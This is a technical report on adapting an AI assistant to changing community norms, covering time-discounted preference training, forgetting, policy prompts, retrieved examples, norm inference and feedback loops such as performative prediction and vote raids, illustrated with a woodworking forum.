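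### Choosing a discount without knowing the change

A forum's owner can choose a discount factor by testing several on the forum's past votes. Using a time-ordered split, the owner could, for example, train versions of the reward model with discount factors of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 on votes up to the end of March, then test them on votes from April to June. Repeating this with other cut-off dates would show whether the same discount factor consistently performs best. The owner should keep the most recent votes out of these comparisons for a final check.

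With 300 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Testing every version on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, but it may still not be precise enough to distinguish the 0.95 version from the 0.97 version. If the synthetic results carry over, the exact value matters little within a fairly wide range.

A more serious limitation is that norms may change more in the future than they did in the test years. If nothing changed in those years, a factor of 1 will probably score best, and the model will adapt very slowly to any later change. An owner could use a fairly mild discount in normal times and, after repeated probe rounds confirm an abrupt change, give much less weight to the affected kinds of votes from before it. Votes on other subjects can keep their normal weights, so that if members come to dislike bluntness, the model still remembers which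 answers about wood glue they found useful.

### Updating the existing model

The calculations so far assume that the developer trains from the original model each time. In continual preference training, the developer instead trains the current assistant further, using only new pairs. This takes less compute. The old norm can survive even though the old votes aren't in the new training data, because DPO keeps the new model close to a reference model.

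*φ-DPO* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses the model from the previous stage as the reference so that new training doesn't erase earlier skills. With this reference in the DPO formula, training on new votes adjusts the old model's preferences instead of replacing them. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, ideal training on the old votes left the woodworking assistant about a million times as likely to write the blunt answer as the gentle one.

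The owner now trains the assistant on new votes alone, of which only 30% favour the blunt answer. With the old assistant as the reference, the ideal result still writes the blunt answer about 220 times as often as the gentle one. A second round of similar votes, with the updated assistant as the reference, would make the gentle answer about 22 times as likely as the blunt one. If the owner had gone back to the original model as the reference, a single round would have made the gentle answer about 4,800 times as likely.

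Real ratios would again be less extreme, but the example shows that a developer can discard every old vote and still preserve the old norm if the reference model has learned it.

### What a model forgets

Training on new pairs can also damage behaviour that nobody wanted to change. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. For example, the woodworking assistant might learn a gentler tone from last month's votes but become worse at judging advice about chisels, which those votes rarely covered.

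In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on a second, using the first-stage model as the reference for the second stage. They tested four pairs of objectives in both orders. They defined accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the model had moved towards the preferred response relative to the original model, so 50% means no overall movement.

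| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First objective, before second stage | First objective, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
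| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The second stage of training lowered performance on the first objective by up to 10.7 points in some cases and improved it in others. Training on honesty improved instruction following and vice versa, probably because the same responses tend to do well on both. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF hardly changed, which Bhandari and colleagues link to its much stronger training signal.

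Averages also hid changes in individual pairs. After the switch from helpful to harmless training in HH-RLHF, about 39% of the helpfulness pairs had improved, and the largest losses were among the pairs the model had been most confident about. An owner who checked only the overall score could miss that the assistant had become worse at something it used to do reliably.

Bhandari and colleagues compared the directions of the two sets of training updates and found them almost at right angles in all eight cases. They suggest that the model forgot earlier preferences through indirect effects, such as no longer training on the old data, rather than because the second objective pushed directly against the first. They treat this explanation as tentative because they measured only the small set of added parameters that they trained.

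None of these experiments included a reversed judgment. In HH-RLHF, for instance, the two objectives shared under 1% of their prompts and had no pairs with flipped labels. The study is therefore informative about accidental damage to the assistant's other habits, but if a forum now prefers the reply it used to reject, retraining on its new judgments would probably produce updates that oppose the old ones.

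### Remembering the right things

Much research on continual training aims to prevent any forgetting. *LifeAlign* (2025) defines success as doing well on both the newest preferences and all the earlier ones. Its method trains selectively on new preferences and condenses what the model has learned into a long-term memory. That goal makes sense when the preferences concern different tasks, but it is wrong for the table leg question, where the assistant can't satisfy both the old norm and the new one.

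*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, argues that when the targets of alignment change, the main difficulty is conflict between preferences, not just forgetting. A developer then has to decide which values to keep, which to update, and which to apply only in certain contexts. The survey lists time-based weighting as one way to decide how far new preferences should override old ones.

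Replay, a common protection against forgetting, mixes stored examples from earlier training with the new ones. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes how this repeated exposure keeps reinforcement learning systems from losing what they learned early on. After a judgment shift, replaying a random sample of old votes would also train the model on the old norm. The forum's owner could replay only pairs that current members still judge the same way, using probe results to decide which kinds of votes qualify. For example, the owner would drop old votes for bluntness but probably keep old votes between a correct and an incorrect answer about glue.

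The training method matters too. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, found that supervised fine-tuning could quickly degrade general abilities, even when the training mixture was broad and included replayed data. DPO was much more robust in the same setting. If that holds for smaller projects, updating the assistant by having it imitate last month's best replies is riskier than training it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

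### A time weight for acceptance density

Discounting could also work without votes, in a method like the one Gerard and Volkova use to rank replies by acceptance density. The following formula is only an illustration, and there seem to be no published tests of it:

density(r) = Σ γ^(age_i) K(e(r), e(r_i)) / Σ γ^(age_i)

As before, K measures how close two embeddings are, and age_i is the age of past reply i. In the earlier example with equally tight clusters, monthly discounting with γ = 0.95 would mean that gentle replies overtake blunt ones in density after about 18 months instead of nine years. Where blunt replies cluster more tightly, this would take about two and a half years instead of 24.

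The time weight wouldn't help if the search for similar contexts returned only old threads. If every reply in the sum is eight years old, they all get the same weight, which cancels out and leaves the density unchanged. The developer would also have to apply the time weight during the search, which would then return less similar contexts.

Discounting older judgments would also leave less data for each estimate. If the 150 nearest contexts were spread evenly over eight years, the discount would reduce them to an effective sample of about 60.

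### Small communities

The best discount depends on how many votes a community gets. Suppose the share of members who prefer the blunt answer is near 50% and falling by half a point a month. The table combines the error from lagging behind the change with the random error from having few votes, in percentage points:

| Monthly discount factor | Typical error with 4 votes a month | Typical error with 100 votes a month |
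|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.90 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 9.5 |

Of these values, 0.90 is best for the quiet forum and 0.70 for the busy one. Even with the best value for each, the quiet forum's error is three times as large, so its model can't track members' opinions as closely. Copying a discount from a busy community would increase that error further.

A small forum could get more from its votes by discounting different kinds of judgment at different rates. Opinions about tone may need a half-life of a year, while votes on whether an answer about wood movement is correct might stay useful for ten. The forum could also measure age in votes instead of months, with every 50 votes counting as one step. Spring's votes would then keep their weight through a summer when nobody voted. Son and colleagues' proof assumes that every step contains a minimum number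 of pairs, and measuring age in votes comes closer to meeting that assumption. The drawback is that the model couldn't account for opinions that changed while nobody was voting.

### Norms that come back

Discounting works badly for norms that recur, such as the taste for merciless criticism during the woodworking forum's November contest. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, training at the end of October would give votes from past Novembers about 6% of the total weight, compared with about 8% under pooled training. Discounting therefore makes the assistant slightly less prepared for the contest. A six-month window would contain no November votes.

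Business forecasting has a similar problem. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) compares models that look for decline relative to the preceding months with models that compare the same season in consecutive years. The year-over-year models identified real declines better on a set of retail items (AUROC 0.754 against 0.631), but only slightly better on tourism data (0.817 against 0.795). Sales figures aren't norms, but the same correction is easy to apply to the contest. The owner could give last November's votes full weight, give earlier Novembers less weight the older they are, and largely ignore the months between.

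That works only when the owner knows the schedule. *Agent or Human?* describes an old pattern that returned without one. A classifier that the researchers never updated recognised Copilot's code with an AUROC of 0.83 in July 2025 and 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. During the weak period, fewer of Copilot's code changes carried a standard template from its workflow. A classifier retrained only on data from those months might have stopped using the template just before it became useful again.

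Keeping old versions of the model is an easy precaution. Each month the owner could test a few archived versions on the latest votes. If one from two years ago suddenly scores higher than the current assistant, an old norm may have returned. With only a few hundred votes and many archived versions, one could also score higher by chance, so the owner should check it against the following month's votes before putting it back into use.

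## Reading current norms when the model responds

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and include current evidence of the norm in every request. The woodworking forum's assistant would receive the question about the cracked table leg together with the forum's rules, or with some recent replies and members' reactions to them. When the norm changes, the owner edits this text instead of retraining the model. Son and colleagues tried adding only the date, which leaves the model to infer what members thought at that time.

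Leibo and colleagues argue for something similar in their theory of appropriateness, which treats a group's shared sense of acceptable behaviour as a way for people with different values to live together. They think chatbots often sound bland or out of place because they have so little information about the situation, such as who is present and what the app is for. They would fix this mostly by putting that information in the prompt, since changing weights is "expensive and slow". But they expect written rules to work better for broad bans, such as one on obscenity, than for details that depend on context.

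### Putting the written rules in the prompt

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested this approach on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled by hand. They gave models different amounts of Bluesky's policy: definitions of the harms, the reasons behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

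If the woodworking forum's only rule was "be civil", a model would probably remove too much in the same way, deleting "you ignored the grain" along with real insults. The owner would have to write down exceptions that members take for granted. Bluesky's published policy has a similar gap. It doesn't include the instructions for human moderators, so the researchers used the rules of Hive, a company whose software automatically labels some of Bluesky's content.

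With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 2.7% of those posts were unsafe, so the comparison depends on about 27 posts, of which Gemini caught about 18 and Bluesky about three. The researchers judged the posts by their own reading of the policy, so some of Bluesky's apparent misses could be posts that its moderators had chosen to tolerate.

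The policy stayed the same throughout these tests, and Majumdar and colleagues leave open how models would respond to a revision.

### Whether a model follows a changed rule

A model can seem to follow a policy when it is only flagging what it learned to classify as harmful in training. Researchers can test for this by changing the rule and keeping the post the same.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 265 images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. The same anatomical picture can pass under a policy that allows nudity in medical or educational material and fail under one that bans all nudity. Nearly all the images appear with at least one policy that allows them and one that prohibits them. Their policy shift score gives credit only when a model handles such a reversal correctly, so a model that ignores the policy gets zero.

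| Model | Accuracy (%) | Policy shift score | Seconds per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.2 | 18.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 67.2 | 29.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 | 6.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 | 0.2 |

People were about 89% accurate on the same task. F1 scores alone would have hidden much of the problem. One small Qwen model had an F1 of 61 but a policy shift score of 2.4. When half the correct answers are "unsafe", a model that calls everything unsafe gets an F1 of 67.

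Song and colleagues trained the last model in the table themselves. They showed it the same image under two policies, one that blocks the image and one that permits it, and penalised the model unless it rated the image as clearly more unsafe under the blocking policy. The model scored 70.4 on policies it hadn't seen in training. A developer may therefore be able to train a model once to read policies and then change the policy without retraining it. The commercial models in the table are older than the ones Majumdar and colleagues used, so newer ones may do better.

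Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test on text. They took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although its developers built it to follow policies written in ordinary language.

Deleting the whole policy made these models call nearly everything safe, so they were using the text, but they didn't reliably connect each verdict to the rule that justified it. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training eroded its ability to reason about policies. That is a lot to infer from one specialised model, but results for Llama Guard, Meta's model for screening unsafe content, are consistent with it. In the Bluesky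 test, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model Meta had made it from scored 0.44. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's developers trained and tested it under a single definition of harm.

The woodworking assistant could have the same problem. If its training rewarded bluntness for years, adding a one-sentence rule in favor of gentler replies may not be enough. These studies tested moderation verdicts rather than the tone of replies, so the owner would have to check, for example by giving the assistant the same 50 questions with the new rule, without it, and with a rule requiring bluntness. If the replies barely change, the assistant is following its training instead of the written rule.

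### Retrieving recent examples

Examples can convey norms that nobody has written down. For each new post, a program searches the archive for useful examples and adds them to the prompt, along with how the community treated them. This shows the model whether people approved, whereas the density method only measures how typical a reply is.

Majumdar and colleagues gave models ten moderated posts for each of Bluesky's labels, plus ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best. With them, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.59, nearly the same as the 0.60 it scored with the written policy.

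Choosing the moderated posts most similar to the new one worked worse because the models then flagged too many posts, especially as rude. One likely reason is that the prompt contained about 90 violations and only ten safe posts, which came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. A crude joke would look far more like the removed posts than like an official announcement. An owner who retrieves similar posts should therefore include some that members accepted.

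Using examples instead of the written policy also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and the commercial models roughly three times as expensive. Many of the examples contained images, so a text-only forum would probably pay much less.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, avoid long prompts by letting past cases decide directly. Their system, built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, works as follows:

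1. A language model summarises a new post in a fixed format and keeps the phrases that might break a rule.
2. The system turns the summary into an embedding and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library.
3. Each case votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the post. The required similarity differs from case to case.
4. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human.

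Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases. The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. A revised policy changed the labels of 10,000 of them. The table gives recall, averaged over four levels of risk.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written policy only | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Retrieved examples with old labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
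| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that reads retrieved examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw with updated labels | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The second row shows how much stale examples reduce accuracy. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative, because the table probably compares an updated library with an outdated model rather than a retrained one. If a model that was right 76.6% of the time kept giving its old answers after a fifth of the labels changed, it would be right between about 61% and 66% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's 65.6% is within that range.

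Class-RAG's result also falls within the 63% to 67% range expected of a model that hadn't adapted. If its library contained the new labels, this would be another case of training outweighing the supplied evidence.

Lu and colleagues call their method training-free, but it still needs human labour. If a fifth of the labels changed in a library of 40,000 cases, moderators would have to relabel about 8,000. The summarising model also needed 100,000 annotated posts, though only once.

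The researchers warn that the method depends on the library's accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness. Many near-identical cases can outweigh the rest without adding information. On the woodworking forum, hundreds of old "you ignored the grain" replies could do this, so the owner should keep only a few.

A small forum may not have enough recent examples. Suppose that 70% of current voters prefer the gentle answer, and the assistant follows the majority of the latest votes. With five votes, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time, and with fifteen, it would be wrong 5% of the time. At four votes a month, collecting fifteen would take nearly four months. This works only for questions that come up often. For rarer ones, the owner has to choose between recent examples about something else and relevant examples from years ago.

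### Inferring a norm from sanctions

A newcomer to a forum can often work out the rules by noticing which replies people ignore or criticise. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this ability normative competence in *Reading the Room*, and define it as identifying which norms a community enforces from interaction, without relying on knowledge from earlier training.

In one experiment, three language models discussed difficult exam questions. Two GPT-5-nano models already knew a hidden norm, and the newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, didn't. When the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal", so that the newcomer couldn't rely on conventions it already knew. The newcomer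 mostly watched at first and participated more over the course of 50 questions.

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions learned almost nothing. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, and using a stronger model such as Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a component, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four versions:

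- Direct Edit rewrites a message to match transcripts of the other agents' discussions.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in words and then applies the description.
- The contrastive version compares accepted messages with messages that the others refused to answer.
- The theory-of-mind version also keeps track of what each agent seems to believe about the norm.

These methods did better, but not reliably. Direct Edit followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B, presumably because a wrong description harms every later edit. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase succeeded 61% of the time across methods, while using a word an exact number of times succeeded only 17% of the time. Some results seem almost random. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with one model did so 62% of the time for "gramblix"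 but only 2% of the time for "zorbax".

The researchers conclude that models need a dedicated structure for learning norms, but part of the improvement may have come from the prompts. The researchers told the memory-only newcomer to re-establish dialogue if others avoided it, but not that the others might be enforcing a hidden norm. In the modules' instructions, they told the model to match the others' communication patterns or to look for a norm. A memory-only newcomer with the same hint might have done better.

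In another experiment, individual agents also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star or the word "velmish". The newcomer copied these too, and the methods that followed the real norm best tended to copy the most habits. One module correctly identified the lightning-bolt norm but also listed the star and "velmish" as requirements.

Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the models didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

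A forum assistant that learned this way might fail to distinguish what members do from what they approve of. If a popular woodworker ended every reply with a Latin proverb, the assistant could start doing so too. Real norms may be easier to learn than "drendal", because models have already learned a lot about politeness. But each community's norm stayed the same in these experiments, so no model had to give up an old one. If a forum's norm did change, an assistant used to bluntness would have to detect that blunt replies were now met with silence instead of upvotes.

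### Learning a norm before using it

Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems should learn from the signals people already use to enforce norms. They thought a button for approving or disapproving of a response would miss too much. A system could instead detect praise and criticism in ordinary replies, notice when people abandon a conversation, and use moderators' past decisions. It could also learn which signals matter in each community, since some may use the dislike button and others sarcastic comments. Much of the evidence would come from people correcting one another, so the system wouldn't have to make every mistake itself.

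Under the proposal, a system could learn norms continually but wait to act on a new one until that norm had passed stress tests, including tests against users who deliberately send false signals.

On the woodworking forum, a program might detect an increase in complaints about harsh replies and draft a rule: "Don't tell beginners to throw their work away." The owner would run the assistant on old questions with and without the draft rule, then ask a sample of members which answers they prefer. The owner would activate the rule only if members preferred the answers written with it. This would also help with the copying problem, because members could reject a draft rule that required Latin proverbs.

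The proposal comes from a theoretical work that doesn't test such a system. The waiting period also removes some of the speed that makes prompts attractive. A two-week delay would probably do little harm for a rule about tone, but it could be too long for a rule about a new kind of scam.

### One rule change by both routes

Suppose the woodworking forum's moderators adopt that rule on 1 March, with an exception for work that could injure someone, such as a chair about to collapse. The owner could add the rule to the assistant's prompt or retrain the assistant.

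If the owner adds the rule and a few examples to the prompt, they apply to the next question. The owner would be sensible to spend an afternoon first on test questions whose correct answers have changed, including some about dangerous chairs.

If the owner instead keeps retraining on votes with a monthly discount of 0.95, the gentle answer may not win for 18 months, as in the earlier example. It would be faster to ask members to judge the affected old pairs again, replace the outdated labels, and retrain from the original model. Recruiting members, training and testing might take a few weeks.

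| | Rule in the prompt | Retraining on new judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the change applies | Hours | Weeks, or longer if votes are scarce |
| Main work | Writing the rule and testing it | Collecting judgments, training and testing |
| Cost of each request | Higher, because the model reads the rules every time | No extra text to read |
| Unwritten norms | Only through examples | Learned from votes, if there are enough |
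| Undoing the change | Delete the rule | Restore the previous model |
| Likely failure | Old habits override the rule | Old votes or the reference model preserve the old norm |

The running cost depends on the number of requests. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 judge their 4,000 posts with written instructions, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, a forum with 1,000 posts a month would pay about $12 a month, which is probably too little to justify the trouble of retraining. A platform with a million posts a day would pay about $12,000 a day and would have good reason to train a smaller model.

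Prompts are also easier to audit. A saved prompt history shows which rules applied on any date, and in a system like CaseLaw the owner can look up the cases that counted toward a decision. After retraining, it's hard to trace a reply to particular votes, even if the owner has kept all the data. But a model's explanation can cite a rule that had no effect on its verdict. The owner can check by deleting the rule and running the same post again, as Li and colleagues did. If the verdict stays the same, the rule probably didn't decide it.

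A forum that relies on a commercial model has to repeat these checks whenever the provider updates it. An update to GPT-4o lowered recall in Zhan and colleagues' test, and a similar update could change how the model interprets a rule.

The owner can add the new rule to the prompt in March while members judge the old pairs again. If the assistant still tells beginners to throw their work away in 10 of 50 test questions, the owner can retrain it on the members' new judgments.

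## Feedback loops, manipulation and the choice of which norms to follow

Members can judge only the posts they see, so a model that removes posts or writes many of the replies affects the evidence its developer will later use to correct it.

### How a filter can hide a changed norm

Suppose the woodworking forum has turned against bluntness, and its owner installs a filter that removes blunt replies before anyone can vote on them. When the filter is installed, members accept 20% of blunt replies. Two years later they would accept 60%, perhaps because many professionals have joined and want quick answers. But nobody can vote on blunt replies, so the acceptance data doesn't show the change. Tracking disagreement between the model and the voters wouldn't reveal it either, because that method also needs votes.

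Retraining may then strengthen the old norm. If the developer leaves the removed replies out of the training data, nothing new contradicts the old judgments. If the forum's log doesn't distinguish the filter's removals from a moderator's, the developer may count them all as rejections, and 10,000 removals would add as many labels in favour of the old norm. Giving recent data more weight makes this worse, because the newest labels for blunt replies all come from the filter.

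The owner can estimate the missing judgments by releasing a random sample of the replies that the filter would remove. Out of 10,000 such replies, the owner releases 2%, or 200, and members vote on them as usual. Each reply had a 1 in 50 chance of release, so each of the 200 judgments gets a weight of 50. If members accept 120 of the 200, they would probably have accepted about 120 × 50 = 6,000 of the 10,000. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%, far above the old 20%.

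The weights also matter in training. Suppose members also judged 40,000 replies that the filter let through in the normal way. Without weights, the 200 released replies would make up only 0.5% of the data and could have almost no effect on the model. Weighting raises their share to 20%, the same as the share of blunt replies among all the replies people actually wrote.

This works only if the replies are chosen at random. If a moderator picked the 200 mildest replies, the weights would make members look more tolerant than they are. Weighting also can't correct for a type of post that never gets through.

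Large weights also magnify errors. These 40,200 judgments estimate the overall acceptance rate only about as precisely as 4,600 unweighted ones would, by the effective sample size formula used earlier for discounting. If troublemakers controlled the votes on 20 of the released replies, they could move the estimate for blunt replies by 10 points.

The experiment can also hurt people. If members reject 40% of the released replies, 80 unwelcome replies will have reached beginners who had asked for help. That harm is probably justified if the replies are curt remarks about wood grain and the owner learns that the filter removes thousands of acceptable replies. Releasing threats or someone's home address would be indefensible, and an owner who would ban those regardless of members' views doesn't need to measure their acceptance.

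Releasing clearly bad replies at a lower rate than borderline ones reduces the harm. Suppose the filter rates 2,000 of the replies as borderline and 8,000 as clearly bad. Releasing 8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second still yields 200 judgments, but members see only 40 clearly bad replies instead of 160. The weights become 12.5 and 200, so the estimate for the clearly bad replies is much noisier. The owner could instead show removed replies privately to volunteers. That would spare the beginners, although people who volunteer to read abuse may mind it less than the average member.

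### Whether automation freezes contested norms

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) argued that an automated moderation system would restrict future speech according to past judgments even if everyone agreed with its training data. They think a healthy public sphere must be able to forbid things it used to allow, and vice versa. They expect automation to make conflict worse where community members already disagree about the standard.

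Binns and colleagues' experiment instead tested whether it matters who supplies the labels. Using 100,000 Wikipedia comments that paid workers had rated for toxicity, they trained some classifiers on men's ratings and others on women's. Both kinds caught about 46% or 47% of the comments that men found toxic, but only 42% or 43% of those that women found toxic. The classifiers therefore missed a larger share of what women found toxic, though the paper describes the opposite error, wrongly flagging more speech that women found acceptable. Switching from men's to women's training labels changed the results by only one percentage point.

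The experiment did not measure change over time, so the claim about freezing rests on reasoning, which is sound for a filter that nobody updates or samples from. But human moderators can apply old standards just as persistently, and an owner can change a filter's threshold in an afternoon, faster than a long-serving moderator is likely to change their standards.

### When the model changes what members want

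A reply assistant can change members' judgments as well as the record of them, because people get used to what they read. Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the distribution it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analysed what happens when a developer deals with this by retraining again and again:

θ_(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

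Here θ_t is the model in round t, and D(θ_t) is the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use produces the same model.

Suppose the woodworking assistant writes a share b of its replies bluntly, and after a year of reading them, members would like that share to be 20% + b/2. Each year the owner retrains the assistant to match. Starting from 80%, the share falls to 60%, 50%, 45% and 42.5%, and settles at 40%. At that point the share matches what members want, so no monitoring method would raise an alarm. But if the assistant had never written bluntly, they would have wanted only 20%. Agreement between a model and its community therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a norm the community would hold without the model's influence.

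The paper's main theorem guarantees that retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. In the example, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is one half, so the condition holds. If members' ideal were 20% + b instead, ε would be 1, and the share of blunt replies would rise by 20 points a year until it reached 100%.

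Members might also react against the assistant. If their ideal share were 100% − b, an assistant that started at 80% would alternate between 20% and 80% with each retraining. The stable point is 50%, but retraining never reaches it. *Performative Prediction* gives a similar toy case with no stable point, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Old data can help here. If the owner trained on the judgments from all rounds so far, the assistant would go from 80% to 20% and then stay at 50%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining methods that also use data from earlier rounds reach a stable point in a broader class of problems. Including old judgments delays a model's response to a real change in norms, but it can also stop the model from adjusting to reactions that its own last update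 caused.

The theorem doesn't cover language models. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the three conditions fails. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction* adds that ordinary convexity isn't enough, and the loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This fits a forum better, since members react to the model's replies and never see its weights.

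A forum's owner also doesn't know ε. The owner could estimate it by changing the assistant's tone for a month or two and checking whether votes on replies written by people move in the same direction.

### Whether models reinforce existing opinions

Members may also read the assistant's replies as evidence of what everyone else thinks. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as double counting. A group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations and reports a belief to the system, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they reported. Their next reports are therefore more confident, and the system combines those too.

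Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the trust that the system places in each person's report, and λ₂ the trust that people place in the system. A trust of 1 means treating someone else's belief as equal to one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group will never settle on the true value, however many observations its members make. Otherwise it always does. With 100 people, the group fails if both kinds of trust are above 0.1, which seems a low bar. The researchers point out, though, that people tend to place less trust in any one report as a group grows.

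The theorem applies only loosely to a forum, because a norm isn't an unknown number with a true value independent of the members. It fits members' guesses about each other better. Members who upvote harshness only because they think the others enjoy it may take a harsh assistant as further proof that they do. If the owner told members that the assistant had learned from their own votes, they would have less reason to count its tone as a separate opinion.

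The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on topics from r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted another copy that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the copies to consult this adviser and how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence during the discussion. Copies of one model may also agree more easily than people do.

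Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. This would make sense if newer versions had absorbed users' opinions and were repeating them, but an update also changes many other things about a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

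Research on recommender systems, the closest parallel, is also unsettled. The same paper cites experiments in which recommendations created echo chambers, others with opposite findings, and reviews that reached no firm conclusion. The hypothesis is plausible, but data from real users support it only weakly.

There seems to be little research on how AI-written posts change a community's standards, but the effect of chatbots on participation is better documented. Fono and colleagues cite findings that posts on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, fell by 25% within months of ChatGPT's release and that the remaining questions became harder. If the people with easy questions have left, the mix of voters has probably changed too.

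### Raids, factions and people who leave

People can also distort acceptance data on purpose. Gerard and Volkova warn that coordinated voting or engagement could poison the preferences that their density method learns, especially in communities where safeguards are weak or a few people hold most of the power.

The faster a model adapts to real changes, the more a raid can influence it. Suppose raiders double the number of votes on the woodworking forum for one month. Just after the raid, their share is about 0.8% if the owner pools ten years of votes, about 5% with a monthly discount of 0.95, and about 23% with a discount of 0.70. An owner who wants to adapt quickly should therefore hold new votes back until someone has checked them for signs of a raid. Giving every account the same total weight would limit a few very active raiders, but it wouldn't help against hundreds of fake accounts.

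A faction inside the community is harder to deal with. For example, 50 of the forum's 1,000 members might believe in using only hand tools. They vote on every thread, cast 40% of all votes, and reject every answer that recommends a power tool. The other members accept 80% of such answers. The recorded acceptance rate is 0.6 × 80% = 48%, but it would be 76% if every member counted equally. Checks for new accounts would miss the faction because its members are established, and waiting wouldn't help because they have no plans to leave.

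A random sample of members would reveal the gap but wouldn't prove that anyone cheated. The 50 may care more than other members, and they may write most of the forum's best answers. If they argue openly and win people over, they are changing the norm in the way norms usually change. It is more worrying if they coordinate in secret, or if they become moderators and remove their opponents' posts, which also removes those views from the data.

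Acceptance of a norm can also rise because the norm drives out people who object to it. Suppose 60 of 100 voters reject harsh replies and 40 accept them. An assistant trained on old votes keeps writing harshly, and 45 of the 60 leave. Acceptance among the remaining voters is 73%, up from 40%. Retraining on the new votes would make the assistant harsher, and some of the 15 remaining objectors might leave too.

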